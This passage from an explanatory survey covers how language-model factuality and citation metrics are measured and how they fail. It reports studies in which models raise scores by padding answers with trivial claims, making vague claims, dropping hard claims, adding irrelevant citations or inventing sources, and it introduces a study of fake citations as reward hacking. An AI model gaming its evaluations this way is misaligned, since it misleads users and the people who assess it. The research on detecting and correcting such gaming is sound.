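The guarantee is also an average over questions. A filter set to 80% could be right 95% of the time on easy questions and 50% on hard ones. The share of error-free answers also depends on which questions are used for calibration. When Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split their 50 questions at random into halves for calibration and testing, this share varied with a standard deviation of about nine percentage points. They expect this variation to shrink with more calibration data.

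Exchangeability is the most fragile assumption, since ordinary changes to a product can break it. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) lists some of these, such as changes in how users phrase their questions, which model writes the answers, or which model splits them into claims. Changing the settings of the same model can matter too. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) tested eight small models on four datasets while varying their temperature (how randomly they choose words) and quantization (how coarsely the software rounds their internal numbers to save memory). Tests that used the same settings for calibration and evaluation substantially overstated how reliable the models would be after the settings changed. An operator who calibrates a filter and later switches to a cheaper configuration can therefore no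 longer rely on the original guarantee.

Other researchers have tried to reduce how much the reader loses to the filter. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) adjusts the threshold to each prompt. It uses one set of labelled examples to estimate how high the safe cutoff usually is for prompts of that kind, and a second set to calibrate what remains. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) criticizes filtering because it often leaves answers incomplete or unhelpful, and because a language model used to fill the gaps may invent new claims. Its method instead calibrates how the system samples its answers, so nothing has to be deleted afterwards.

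### Rules about evidence

*Upholding Epistemic Agency* (Jülich, 2026) proposes labeling claims on high-stakes subjects as Asserted, Denied or Undetermined according to the available evidence. A system may assert or deny a claim only if it can show a certificate that anyone can inspect and challenge, such as cited records and a computation that others can check. Otherwise it must return Undetermined, even if it is 99% confident.

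Jülich's reason is political, because he thinks fluent, confident verdicts can weaken people's ability to judge for themselves, even when the confidence is well calibrated. Conformal methods can contribute evidence to a certificate, but he doesn't accept a high probability as permission to state a claim without qualification. The labels describe the state of the evidence, not the truth of the claim, so they can change. The 1931 opening date might be labeled Asserted while the survey is the only record, then lose that label when the county publishes a correction.

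*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) proposes giving each answer a card with one of four verdicts: Certified, Partial, Residue or Abstain. "Residue" is what is left of an answer after the system drops the claims it can't certify. The method records evidence for and against each claim separately and blocks an answer if the contradicted claims have too much weight. In a test on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several documents, it caught every planted contradiction and wrongly blocked answers 6.4% of the time. A simpler check based on text similarity wrongly blocked answers 26.6% of the time when set to catch them all.

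Koomullil works for Ascendr, a company that appears to have an interest in this approach, and the result comes from the fifth version of the test protocol. His system also depends on a language model to classify texts as supporting or contradicting a claim. A computer-checked proof can show that the system applied its rule correctly to those classifications, but not that the classifications were right.

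If a tier has several requirements, someone must decide how to combine them. Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026), in *The Open-Box Fallacy*, propose a "minimum composition" rule, under which the weakest component sets the grade. They apply it to deployments of AI in fields such as health care and credit, not to individual claims. Their six components are whether use stays within the approved domain, whether outputs can be checked, whether the operator monitors failures after release, whether a named party is responsible, whether affected people can appeal, and whether there are set procedures for withdrawing the system. Each component $v_i$ of a deployment $d$ is 1 if it is present and well documented, and 0 otherwise. The grade is

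$$\mathrm{VC}_{\min}(d) = \min_i v_i(d).$$

With equal weights, a deployment that has five of the six components but no appeals process would average 83%, but its minimum is 0, so it is not authorized. Konrad and colleagues argue that the components can't compensate for one another, since excellent test results don't help someone who was wrongly refused credit and can't appeal. They allow a weighted average for convenience, as long as it never replaces the full list of six.

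The same reasoning applies to a "verified" label on a claim. A genuine source doesn't make up for a lack of support, so the label should not be based on an average of the two.

However, if an assessor wrongly fails each of the six components 5% of the time, independently, the rule will refuse 26% of sound deployments. The rule also still requires thresholds. For example, someone has to decide what percentage of real use must fall within the approved domain to count as a 1.

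### Passing by luck

An operator rarely checks every claim a system makes, so whether the system meets a threshold depends partly on the sample. Suppose 85% of a system's claims are supported and the operator requires 90% in a sample of 50 claims. The system passes if at least 45 of the 50 are supported. If the claims are independent, the probability of this is

$$\sum_{k=45}^{50} \binom{50}{k}\, 0.85^k\, 0.15^{50-k} \approx 0.22.$$

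The system will therefore pass 22% of the time even though it is five points below the bar. If the developers run the test five times on independent samples, the chance of passing at least once is $1 - 0.78^5$, or about 71%. They might do this without intending to cheat, by making five small changes to the prompt, none of which has any effect, testing after each one, and keeping the version that passed.

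| Claims in the sample | Chance of passing once | Chance of at least one pass in five |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 22% | 71% |
| 200 | 3% | 12% |
| 500 | Under 0.1% | 0.3% |

A good system can also fail by chance. One with 92% of its claims supported would fail the 50-claim test about 21% of the time. Claude Opus 5's certified claim rate would have missed a 40% threshold in one of the three rounds of the Johns Hopkins study.

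A stricter pass mark gives some protection. If the operator required 49 supported claims out of 50, a system at exactly 90% would pass only about 3% of the time and the 85% system 0.3% of the time, but a system at 95% would pass only 28% of the time. Only a larger sample reduces both the chance of passing a weak system and the chance of failing a good one. The operator should also fix the number of attempts in advance and publish all the results.

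Claims in real outputs are not independent, which makes estimates from small samples even less reliable. If a search tool finds the wrong document, every claim based on it may be unsupported. An operator therefore learns less from fifty claims in five answers than from one claim in each of fifty answers.

Rare errors need far larger samples. In *Truthful AI*, a proposal for truthfulness standards, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) point out that if a system makes a serious false statement on one input in 1,000, measuring the rate takes at least thousands of inputs. A system with that error rate has a 37% chance of making no such statement in 1,000 inputs. The test inputs must also resemble real use, which is difficult for general conversation, so Evans and colleagues suggest checking some real conversations after release, if the users consent.

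### When an average hides a grave error

Averages also let trivial claims offset grave ones, even when the sample is perfect. In an illustration from Koomullil, a clinical tool reports 95% support for a recommendation. One of its claims is that the patient's kidney function is within the drug's approved range, but the official label the tool retrieved contradicts this. If an answer has 20 claims and the threshold is 95%, any one claim can fail, however important it is.

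One problem is that a support score usually treats contradicted and unmentioned claims as the same kind of failure. A doctor needs to look up the patient's kidney function if the source doesn't mention it, but should not follow the recommendation if the source contradicts the claim. Koomullil's method therefore sets a separate threshold for contradictions.

Evans and colleagues found a similar problem with averaging accuracy scores, where 1 is a clearly stated truth and 0 an obvious falsehood. A collection of half-truths can lower the average more than one clear lie does, which gives developers too little reason to prevent the lie. They suggest scoring each falsehood as

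$$(1-\text{accuracy})^a.$$

With $a = 1$, two half-truths with an accuracy of 0.5 count as much as one clear lie. With $a = 3$, each half-truth counts as 0.125 of a clear lie, so it takes eight to equal one.

This formula accounts for how false a statement is, but not for how much harm it does. A wrong weight limit for the Marlow Street bridge could kill someone, while an equally wrong date for its last repainting probably couldn't. An operator who cares about the difference has to weight the claims by their consequences or set a separate, higher threshold for the critical ones. Evans and colleagues also suggest searching for a system's worst statements as well as measuring its average. They doubt that any system could avoid every falsehood under such a search, so they propose a weaker requirement, such as never lying to conceal an earlier mistake.

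### A floor or a ranking

People may use a signal with a threshold to reject the worst outputs or to rank the rest. Konrad and colleagues treat their standard as a minimum. Failing it blocks a deployment, while passing only means that an institution may consider the deployment. *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review* (Hullman, 2026) argues that a signal good enough for rejecting the worst outputs may be unsuitable for ranking the rest.

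Hullman distinguishes two uses of AI tools that review scientific papers. Integrity filtering relies on signals that are necessary for good work but don't show that the work is good, such as the absence of fake citations. Epistemic filtering uses signals such as preregistration (publishing an analysis plan before collecting data) to judge which papers are more valuable. Hullman examined 23 recent papers on AI review and found that they often moved from integrity filtering to epistemic filtering without justifying the move.

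She argues against ranking for two reasons. First, the signals are only loosely connected to quality, since a false result can replicate every time if each replication repeats the same measurement error. Second, researchers will adapt to any signal that determines who gets attention and put less effort into work it doesn't measure, such as developing better theories.

One of her calculations shows how much the value of a signal depends on the question. She used a statistical model fitted to psychology studies to estimate how much a reviewer would gain from knowing whether a result was statistically significant or had replicated. Either fact helped the reviewer judge how strong the effect was relative to the noise, but not whether the reported effect went in the right direction.

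Some researchers want to keep such signals and let human reviewers decide how much weight to give them. Hullman replies that if the developers can't explain what a signal means, the average reviewer is unlikely to work it out, and people tend to rely too much on whatever a tool highlights. She cites others who want a moratorium on AI-written reviews until researchers can show that authors can't game them. She thinks they never will, because scientific quality can't be reduced to a few stable signals. She would rather have developers write down what each signal is for and how it could fail. For a "verified" label on medical answers, her template might look like this.

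| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| What the operator wants to know | Whether a nurse can rely on the claim |
| Signal | A judge finds full support in a quotation from a guideline |
| Decision | Show the claim with the label, or send it to a pharmacist |
| Assumption | The guideline is current and the quotation includes any exceptions |
| Failure | The next paragraph of the guideline excludes this patient |
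| Likely misreading | "Verified" means "true" |
| Likely adaptation | The model drops advice that is hard to quote |

Hullman's distinction applies fairly well to citations. Rejecting sources that don't exist is a sensible minimum requirement. Ranking models by their certified claim rate is riskier, because most of GPT-5.4's lead over Claude Opus 5 on that metric came from quoting more fully.

A minimum threshold can also do harm, because a rule that removes every unsupported claim will remove true ones that nobody has written down. An operator could avoid this by keeping unsupported claims and labelling them as such.

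### Negligent falsehoods

Evans and colleagues propose that AI systems should avoid negligent falsehoods, whether or not they cite sources. A negligent falsehood is a statement that is unacceptably likely to be false, where the system could feasibly have recognised this. The threshold for "unacceptably likely" depends on the context and on how confidently the system made the statement. A statement that is more than 50% likely to be true can still fail if the system presented it as settled.

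Evaluators would first estimate how likely the statement is to be false, using all the evidence, including any that emerged later. They would then decide whether the system was negligent, using only information that it had or that its developer should have given it. If the system had good reason to trust the county survey and no access to anything better, its claim that the bridge opened in 1931 would be false but not negligent. If the developer had neglected to include a published correction, the developer could be responsible.

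The test for negligence compares a statement with what other AI systems would say, so that a company can't excuse its mistakes by deploying a weak model. Evans and colleagues imagine a sales system that claims its hats block almost all ultraviolet light when they block only one type, UVB. The claim is negligent if nearly all similar systems would describe the hats more accurately or express uncertainty. This comparison fails if there are no similar systems or they all have the same incentive to exaggerate.

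Alternatively, the evaluators and a group of benchmark AI systems could each score the statement's accuracy. The statement would count as negligent if both scores were below a set threshold. The standard rises as the benchmark systems improve, because they recognise more falsehoods. To limit the cost, evaluators could first use cheap software to predict what a full investigation would find, and investigate fully only when the prediction is uncertain.

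The standard would penalize overconfidence on questions that nobody can settle, such as how minimum wages affect employment, but it would allow a system to take either side with suitable caveats. A system could still mislead people by presenting evidence selectively, and Evans and colleagues rely on users to ask follow-up questions.

The proposal still requires someone to choose the thresholds, and it needs evaluators who understand each subject at least as well as the system does. In 2021, the proposal said that a group of human experts would outperform AI on almost all questions, which is a much less safe assumption now. It anticipated this change and suggested that trusted AI systems could then help evaluate the others, which would make the standard depend on how well people had tested those trusted systems.

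## Raising the score by choosing what to claim

Citation recall, the certified claim rate and similar scores are the number of supported claims divided by the total number of claims. Because the model chooses which claims to make, it can raise its score to a threshold by adding easy claims or leaving out hard ones, without learning anything new or finding better sources.

### Padding, repetition, vagueness and silence

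The ten-sentence answer about the Marlow Street bridge contained eight claims, three of them fully supported, so its certified claim rate was 37.5%. Suppose the model adds eight trivial statements, such as "The bridge is in the county", each supported by a quotation from the survey. The rate rises to 11 out of 16, or 68.75%. The five claims that lacked full support remain, and the additions don't help a reader who wants to know what the bridge cost.

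If $s$ of an answer's $n$ claims are supported and the model adds $m$ trivial ones, the rate becomes

$$\frac{s+m}{n+m},$$

which gets closer to 100% as $m$ grows. To reach 90%, this answer would need 42 trivial claims.

| Change to the answer | Supported claims | All claims | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 8 | 37.5% |
| Add eight trivial claims | 11 | 16 | 68.75% |
| Repeat one supported claim eight times | 11 | 16 | 68.75% |
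| Make the five weak claims vague enough to pass | 8 | 8 | 100% |
| Delete the five weak claims | 3 | 3 | 100% |

A model can raise its score by making vague claims. If it replaces "The bridge cost £40,000" with "The bridge cost a considerable sum", a judge may accept the vaguer claim, or the claim extractor may drop it from the denominator as uncheckable.

Being vague or leaving out a claim is sometimes the right choice. A model that has evidence only for the decade should answer "the 1930s", and Mohri and Hashimoto's conformal filter deliberately deletes doubtful claims. These choices hurt the reader when the model leaves out something it could have supported, or when the answer no longer covers the question.

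### Core

In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested padding and repetition on FActScore, which measures factual precision, the share of a text's claims that Wikipedia supports. They wrote a few biographies full of obvious facts and a few that repeated easy ones, then had a language model produce more in each style. They used these to train Mistral-7B and GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, to write the same way.

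| Model and style | FActScore | FActScore with Core |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, normal | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral, uninformative | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral, repetitive | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, uninformative | 82.2% | 0.68% |
| GPT-2, repetitive | 35.4% | 5.35% |

GPT-2 scored 28 points higher than the normal version of Mistral when it wrote trivia. Repetition worked less well for GPT-2, probably because a model has to get a fact about a person right before it can repeat that fact.

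Padding can also hide errors. Jiang and colleagues took ordinary biographies, made about half of the supported claims false, and added sentences from the models trained to pad. With enough padding, the corrupted biographies scored higher than the originals.

Their remedy, Core, selects which claims to check before the checking starts.

1. A person or a language model lists statements that are true of almost anything in the subject area. For biographies, these include "X is a person" and "X exists".
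2. Another model estimates how probable each claim is, given those statements. The claim's weight is $-\log P(c \mid H)$, where $c$ is the claim and $H$ is the list. A claim with a probability of 0.99 has a weight of 0.01, and one with a probability of 0.02 has a weight of 3.9.
3. A program picks the set of claims with the largest total weight in which no claim implies another.

If an answer says that Michael Collins was the Command Module Pilot of Apollo 11 and also that he was a pilot, Core can count only one of these claims, and its weights favour the more specific one. Core also penalises answers that hedge by listing every possibility. A model that says a coin landed heads and also that it landed tails would normally get one claim out of two right. Core keeps the combined claim, which is false, so the score is zero.

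With Core, the corrupted biographies never outscored the originals. But Jiang and colleagues don't claim that it stops every trick, and it depends on entailment models that make mistakes. On medical questions, Core lowered the score of Mistral's normal answers from 83.4% to 71.3%. Core also uses the weights only to select claims, so a fairly vague claim that is selected counts as much as a precise one. "The bridge opened in the twentieth century" would probably be selected, because it doesn't follow from the fact that the bridge exists. An answer with just one informative, supported claim still scores 100%.

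As with "California exists", the padding sometimes comes from the program that extracts the claims. In *VERISCORE*, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) examined claims extracted by SAFE, an earlier system that checks claims against Google search results. SAFE extracted four claims from a text about Longwood House: that it is a place, a Napoleonic museum, one of the best, and one of the best in the world. A source that describes the house only as a Napoleonic museum would support two of the four.

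Song and colleagues designed VeriScore to extract only checkable claims, and 93% of the time annotators preferred its claims to SAFE's. This restriction reduces the trivia that the extractor creates, but the model being scored can still write checkable trivia.

### True claims about different people

True claims can also add up to a false account when it is unclear whom they describe. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) describes a biography of Dick Hanley by Llama-2-13b-chat that gives his birth year as 1936 and his death year as 1970. The birth year is correct for a swimmer named Dick Hanley, but the death year is that of another Dick Hanley, who was in American football. The biography gets a FActScore of 100% because each claim is supported by one of the two men's Wikipedia pages. Citation recall has the same flaw, because each sentence can match its own source even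 if the sources are about different people.

Chiang and Lee collected 500 names that each belong to several people on Wikipedia and gave models passages about those people. Four open models tended to describe people who shared a name as one person. To measure this, Chiang and Lee grouped the claims that a reader would take to be about the same person and checked each group against a single person's page. In human evaluations of two open models, this method lowered scores by 8% to 16%.

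Nobody had trained these models to exploit the flaw. But rewarding a model for its FActScore would not discourage this, and the extra words needed to distinguish between people would not raise the score.

### Rewarding precision and detail

In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) used VeriScore as a training reward for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. In an early experiment, they asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It said that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available, and gave many correct facts about immigration law instead.

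Their full reward for an answer with $F$ supported claims out of $T$ is

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu\,\mathbb{1}[\text{answer beats the reference}].$$

The first term is factual precision, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The second rewards detail, measured by the number of supported claims. The third rewards relevance and overall quality. A language model compares the new answer with the original model's answer to the same question, and the new answer earns $\mu$ if it is better. Setting $\lambda$ or $\mu$ to zero removes the corresponding term.

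Chen and colleagues trained a version of the model with each of several combinations. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained version's answers to the original model's. All figures are averages over six benchmarks.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
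| Precision and detail ($\lambda = 0.01$) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance ($\mu = 0.1$) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three ($\lambda = 0.01$, $\mu = 0.1$) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three ($\lambda = 0.1$, $\mu = 0.1$) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Rewarding precision alone raised precision by 24.7 points, but the answers won only 43.5% of comparisons. Some of the improvement was real, since unsupported claims per answer fell by more than half. However, some of the facts were less relevant to the question.

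With a reward for detail, the win rate fell to 36.9%, even though precision rose again. The number of supported claims rose by about eight per answer while the number of unsupported ones barely changed, as in the padded bridge answer. Chen and colleagues looked at the answers and found that the extra claims were mostly general truths with little bearing on the question.

The relevance term reduced the reward for this padding, because an answer full of immigration law is likely to lose to a direct one about Leon Wildes. Rewarding precision and relevance together raised the win rate to 54.4%, but lowered precision by 1.6 points compared with rewarding precision alone.

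The balance between the terms still matters. With $\lambda = 0.1$, increasing supported claims from 23.5 to 44.2 adds about 0.06 to the reward, more than half the 0.1 for winning the comparison. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the same increase adds only 0.006. The higher setting brought back some padding, and the win rate fell below 50%.

Chen and colleagues also trained a model on pairs of answers chosen for their difference in precision. Its precision was 67.8%, almost the same as the 68.1% from rewarding precision and relevance, but its win rate was only 37.8%. An operator who looked only at the precision scores would think the two models were equally good.

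No people checked these results, so the win rates depend on GPT-4o's preferences. Chen and colleagues reduced the risk of training and testing against the same judge by using a much smaller model for the comparisons during training. They acknowledge that the trained model may still have learned quirks of VeriScore.

### Rewarding the points covered

Another way to keep a model on the subject is to list the facts that a good answer should contain. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, generated eight answers to each question with the original model and kept the claims that Wikipedia supported. They removed duplicates and unimportant items to make a checklist for each question, then rewarded the trained model for covering it. The reward also included terms for accuracy. Facts about immigration law would not count towards a checklist on Leon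 Wildes. But the checklist contains only facts that the original model could already produce, so the reward can't detect when an answer omits a fact that the original model never mentions.

Rewarding a model mainly for covering a checklist can also encourage padding. In *EAT YOUR PRECISION*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied rewards based on rubrics, which are lists of weighted points that an answer should cover. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 12,519 medical questions. In the table, recall is the weighted share of points covered, and precision is the share of sentences that are both necessary and correct. GPT-5.4 judged the answers.

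| Reward | Recall | Precision | Average length | Win rate against original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 22.6% | 46.6% | 2,432 | – |
| Points covered | 35.7% | 25.5% | 9,195 | 3.1% |
| Points covered, plus two general criteria | 37.6% | 27.6% | 8,457 | 4.3% |
| Recall and precision | 32.5% | 53.2% | 3,533 | 68.0% |

Training a model with a reward only for the points it covered made its answers nearly four times as long, and GPT-5.4 almost always chose the original model's answers over them. When asked whether allergies cause coughing, the trained model gave a reasonable answer, ended it with "Stay well!", and then started again under a new heading. It recommended the same antihistamine four times. Padding can also introduce errors. In a physics example, the model calculated the right answer and then added a "verification" step that contradicted it.

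Ryu and colleagues tried the simplest fix, adding "every part is needed" and "every claim is correct" to the rubric, but the win rate rose only from 3.1% to 4.3%. Their own method, FORK, tests each sentence for necessity and correctness separately.

The necessity metric gives each point in the rubric one credit, split equally among the sentences that address it. A sentence is necessary if its total credit reaches a threshold that a language model sets for that answer. Suppose the rubric for the bridge lists the opening date, the cost and the architect. An answer gives the date in four sentences and the other two facts in a fifth. The first four sentences get a quarter of a credit each, and the fifth gets two credits. If the threshold is half a credit, only the fifth sentence is necessary. If the answer had given the date only once, both of its sentences would have been necessary, so repeating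 a point can make even the first sentence that states it unnecessary.

The model also judges whether each sentence is correct, and a single factual error makes the sentence fail. With $P$ for precision and $R$ for recall, the reward is

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P\,R}{\beta^2 P + R}.$$

This is a weighted form of the harmonic mean used in citation F1. Setting $\beta$ above 1 gives recall more weight. The result in the table uses $\beta = 1$.

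FORK raised the win rate to 68.0%. The abstract describes this as a rise from 10.6%, but that figure comes from a stronger method that adds new points to the rubric during training.

Most of the gain over the original model came from completeness, which GPT-5.4 scored at 5.73 out of 7, up from 4.83. Factual correctness fell only slightly with FORK, from 4.90 to 4.81, whereas it fell to 3.77 with the plain reward.

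The necessity test treats a point that takes four sentences to explain like a point that the answer repeats four times, dividing the credit in both cases. The test also depends on the rubric, so it could count a useful warning as unnecessary if nobody listed it.

### Short, evasive answers

A model can also score well by saying very little. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that guards against this. Each of the test's 1,719 prompts contains a document and a request that the model must answer from that document. Three language models judge the answer, and each marks it accurate only if the prompt supports every claim that needs support.

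This all-or-nothing rule makes padding useless, since adding trivial claims can't make an answer pass if it contains an unsupported one. But it also strengthens the incentive to leave claims out. If each claim has a 98% chance of being supported, independently of the others, an answer with five claims passes 90% of the time and one with thirty passes only 55%.

FACTS Grounding therefore has an eligibility check, in which the same three models decide whether the answer sufficiently addresses the request. In one example, the question is why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, and the answer says that the company faced challenges that affected its revenue. The document supports this, but the answer is ineligible because it gives no reasons. An ineligible answer counts as inaccurate, however well supported it is.

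The check lowered the nine tested models' average scores by 0.4 to 2.9 points. It also moved Gemini 1.5 Flash from first place to second, behind Gemini 2.0 Flash, although the gap between the two was smaller than the margin of error before and after the check.

An answer counts as ineligible only if all three judges agree that it is, because Jacovi and colleagues wanted to remove only the worst answers. In a test on 450 labelled answers, the judges had false negative rates of 63%, 74% and 81%. The paper doesn't specify which class it treats as positive, but the small number of disqualifications suggests that it is the ineligible answers. If so, the most lenient judge missed 81% of them, and the check as a whole would miss at least that share because all three judges have to agree.

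*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) describes a later version of the test that kept the prompts and updated the judges, so these error rates may no longer apply. Even with perfect judges, the check would only establish that an answer is good enough, so a model could still leave out everything beyond the minimum.

### A target number of facts

F1@K penalizes short answers by counting facts. It comes from the 2024 paper that introduced SAFE and LongFact, a set of questions that call for long answers, and Song and colleagues adopted it for VeriScore. Let $S$ be the number of supported claims in an answer, $C$ the number of all its claims, and $K$ the number of supported claims that a complete answer should have. Precision and recall are

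$$P = \frac{S}{C} \quad \text{and} \quad R_K = \min\left(\frac{S}{K},\, 1\right),$$

and the score is their harmonic mean,

$$F_1@K = \frac{2\,P\,R_K}{P + R_K},$$

or 0 if no claims are supported. With $K = 8$, the versions of the bridge answer would score as follows.

| Answer | Precision | Recall at K | F1@K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (3 of 8 supported) | 37.5% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| One safe claim | 100% | 12.5% | 22.2% |
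| The five weak claims deleted | 100% | 37.5% | 54.5% |
| Eight trivial claims added | 68.75% | 100% | 81.5% |

An answer with one safe claim now scores worse than the original, as intended. But padding an answer with trivial claims raises its score by 44 points, compared with 31 under plain precision, because these claims also count towards recall.

The formula can also encourage guessing. While $S$ is below $K$, the score simplifies to $2S/(C+K)$, and adding a claim raises the expected score if the claim's chance of being supported exceeds half the current score. For the original bridge answer, that threshold is 19%.

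Choosing $K$ is also difficult. Song and colleagues set it for each subject area to the median number of claims extracted from all the tested models' answers. Chen and colleagues consider this semi-arbitrary because it doesn't reflect how many facts a complete answer needs, and they report the number of supported claims instead. A question that needs only two facts has the same $K$ as one that needs forty if both are in the same subject area. If most of the tested models pad their answers, the median rises, and the same concise answer scores lower.

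## Raising the score by choosing what to cite

A model can also raise its score by changing only its citations. It can add more, cite pages that are on topic but don't establish the claim, or invent sources.

### Extra, irrelevant and invented citations

Suppose an answer about the Marlow Street bridge contains eight claims that need a source. Three each have one citation, to a page that fully supports the claim, and the other five have none. The model's search returned ten pages, six of which each support a different one of the eight claims. The table shows how the scores change if the model changes only its citations.

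| Change | Citations | Coverage | Sources that exist | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 37.5% | 100% | 37.5% | 100% |
| Two irrelevant pages added to each cited claim | 9 | 37.5% | 100% | 37.5% | 33.3% |
| An on-topic page added to each uncited claim | 8 | 100% | 100% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| An invented source added to each uncited claim | 8 | 100% | 37.5% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
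| All ten pages cited after every claim | 80 | 100% | 100% | 75% | 7.5% |

Citation coverage is 100% in each of the last three rows. Checking whether the sources exist catches the invented ones but not the on-topic ones. Recall gives no credit for either if the judge reads the cited page. A judge that sees only titles is easier to fool, because a model that invents a source can also invent a title that matches the claim.

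In the last row, recall doubles because six of the eight claims now have a supporting page among their citations, though a reader might have to open ten pages to find it. Liu and colleagues used precision to catch this kind of citation stuffing, and here precision falls to 7.5%. Precision would not have fallen if the extra pages had copied a source that supports the claim.

### What users prefer

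Developers often train chatbots on people's choices between pairs of answers. If people choose answers with more citations without checking them, this training will encourage models to add citations of any kind.

Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, studied 12,652 such choices from the spring of 2025. Visitors to a public website asked a question, saw answers from two anonymous models that could search the web, and voted for the one they preferred. To find out which features went with winning, the researchers used a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each chatbot a strength $s$. They added a term for the difference between the two answers in some feature, such as the number of citations:

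$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A - s_B + \beta x)}}$$

Here $x$ is how far answer A exceeds answer B in that feature, on a normalized scale. A positive $\beta$ means the answer with more of the feature tends to win. The value of $\beta$ was 0.209 for the number of citations.

The researchers then had a language model check the citations in about 800 of the conversations. It split the answers into claims, compared each claim with the page cited for it, and labelled the citation as supporting, irrelevant or contradicting. The coefficient was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. If two chatbots were otherwise equally strong, a one-unit lead in supporting citations would raise the leader's chance of winning from 50% to 57.2%, and the same lead in irrelevant citations would raise it to 56.7%. Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

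Many users may not have opened the cited pages, and some irrelevant citations would have been hard to spot even if they had. Miroyan and colleagues found pages that were loosely related to the claim, and claims that differed subtly from the page's content.

With the number of citations held constant, voters slightly favored answers that cited technical sites, blogs or social media and slightly disfavored answers that cited Wikipedia. Miroyan and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia articles are often too broad for the question or not recent enough. A model trained on these votes might learn to cite a blog post instead of a Wikipedia article, which would leave its citation coverage unchanged.

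All these results are correlations. A system that searches more thoroughly may both cite more pages and give better answers. For example, a version of Sonar Pro that retrieved more web text won 63.9% of its comparisons, while one that retrieved less won 57.6%. Users also preferred longer answers, which have room for more citations of every kind. The votes therefore don't prove that irrelevant citations persuaded anyone. But they show almost no penalty for irrelevant citations, so a reward model trained on them probably wouldn't penalize such citations either.

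In another experiment, Miroyan and colleagues entered a search model on a general chat site and turned off its inline citations to keep this effect from biasing the votes.

### Why researchers preferred fewer citations

Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, found nearly the opposite among scientists. They analysed two existing datasets in which people with access to the cited sources chose between cited answers to scientific questions. SciArena contributed 12,249 comparisons by 102 researchers, and ResearchQA contributed 169 from a pool of 31 PhD-level annotators.

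Besides counting the citations in each answer, Hou and colleagues measured how diverse they were:

$$\text{diversity} = -\sum_{k} p_k \log_2 p_k$$

Each $p_k$ is the fraction of the answer's citations that go to source $k$. Eight citations have a diversity of 0 if they all go to the same survey and 2 if they are spread evenly over four sources.

The table shows how the chance of winning changed, in percentage points, when an answer's lead in a feature increased by one standard deviation.

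| Feature | SciArena | ResearchQA |
|---|---|---|
| More diverse citations | +1.8 | +11.7 |
| More citations | −3.5 | −6.5 |
| More mismatches with the reference list | Not measured | −10.1 |

A mismatch is a citation number in the text with no entry in the reference list, or an entry that the text never cites. It can be a sign that a source was invented, but an invented source that is both cited and listed would not count as a mismatch. The penalty therefore doesn't show that the judges could recognise fake references.

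Nobody has tested why these judges preferred fewer citations when the public seemed to prefer more. One possible reason is that "more citations" means different things in the two studies. Hou and colleagues held diversity constant, so extra citations mostly repeated the same sources. *Search Arena* counted citations without separating new sources from repeated ones. People might like extra sources and dislike repetition, which would fit both results. But an answer that led by one standard deviation on both count and diversity would gain about five points in ResearchQA and lose about two in SciArena, so repetition can't be the whole explanation.

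Both models in a SciArena comparison worked from the same retrieved documents, so extra citations were not a sign of a better search. But each system in *Search Arena* did its own searching, so a long list of sources may have been a sign of more thorough work.

The scientific answers may also have had too many citations already. One example from Hou and colleagues cites four papers for half a sentence, whereas answers to most kinds of question in *Search Arena* averaged about six or seven citations in total. A second source may reassure a reader, but a tenth only adds clutter. Researchers may also be more likely than the general public to open a source, though Hou and colleagues warn that experts take shortcuts too.

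Developers often use language models instead of people to make these choices. Hou and colleagues tested four such judges that had no access to the sources, and none significantly penalized mismatched reference lists. They then altered the references in some answers. Shuffling the words in the titles or giving false years made all four judges less likely to prefer the altered answer, by 5.9 to 20.1 percentage points. Swapping the web addresses, so that most titles no longer matched their links, lowered preference by only 2 to 4 points, and the drop was significant for just two judges. Training a model against judges like these would therefore reward references that look right, with little penalty for links that lead to the wrong page.

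### Fabricated citations after post-training

If training rewards answers for looking well sourced, models might learn to invent sources, which would be a form of reward hacking. Naboulsi (2026) tested this idea in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* and registered the hypotheses and analyses before querying any model.

The study used 900 questions about US federal case law, scientific papers and medical research. A third called for well-known works, a third for real works that few people have cited, and a third for works that don't exist. The models had no search tool, so they had to recall or invent any citation.

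Naboulsi compared twelve published versions, or checkpoints, of three open models: Tülu 3 in two sizes and OLMo 2. The first checkpoint of each model is the base version, which has only learned to continue text. Post-training then turns it into an assistant. The second checkpoint follows supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, and the third follows preference optimization, in which it learns from choices between answers. The fourth is the final release.

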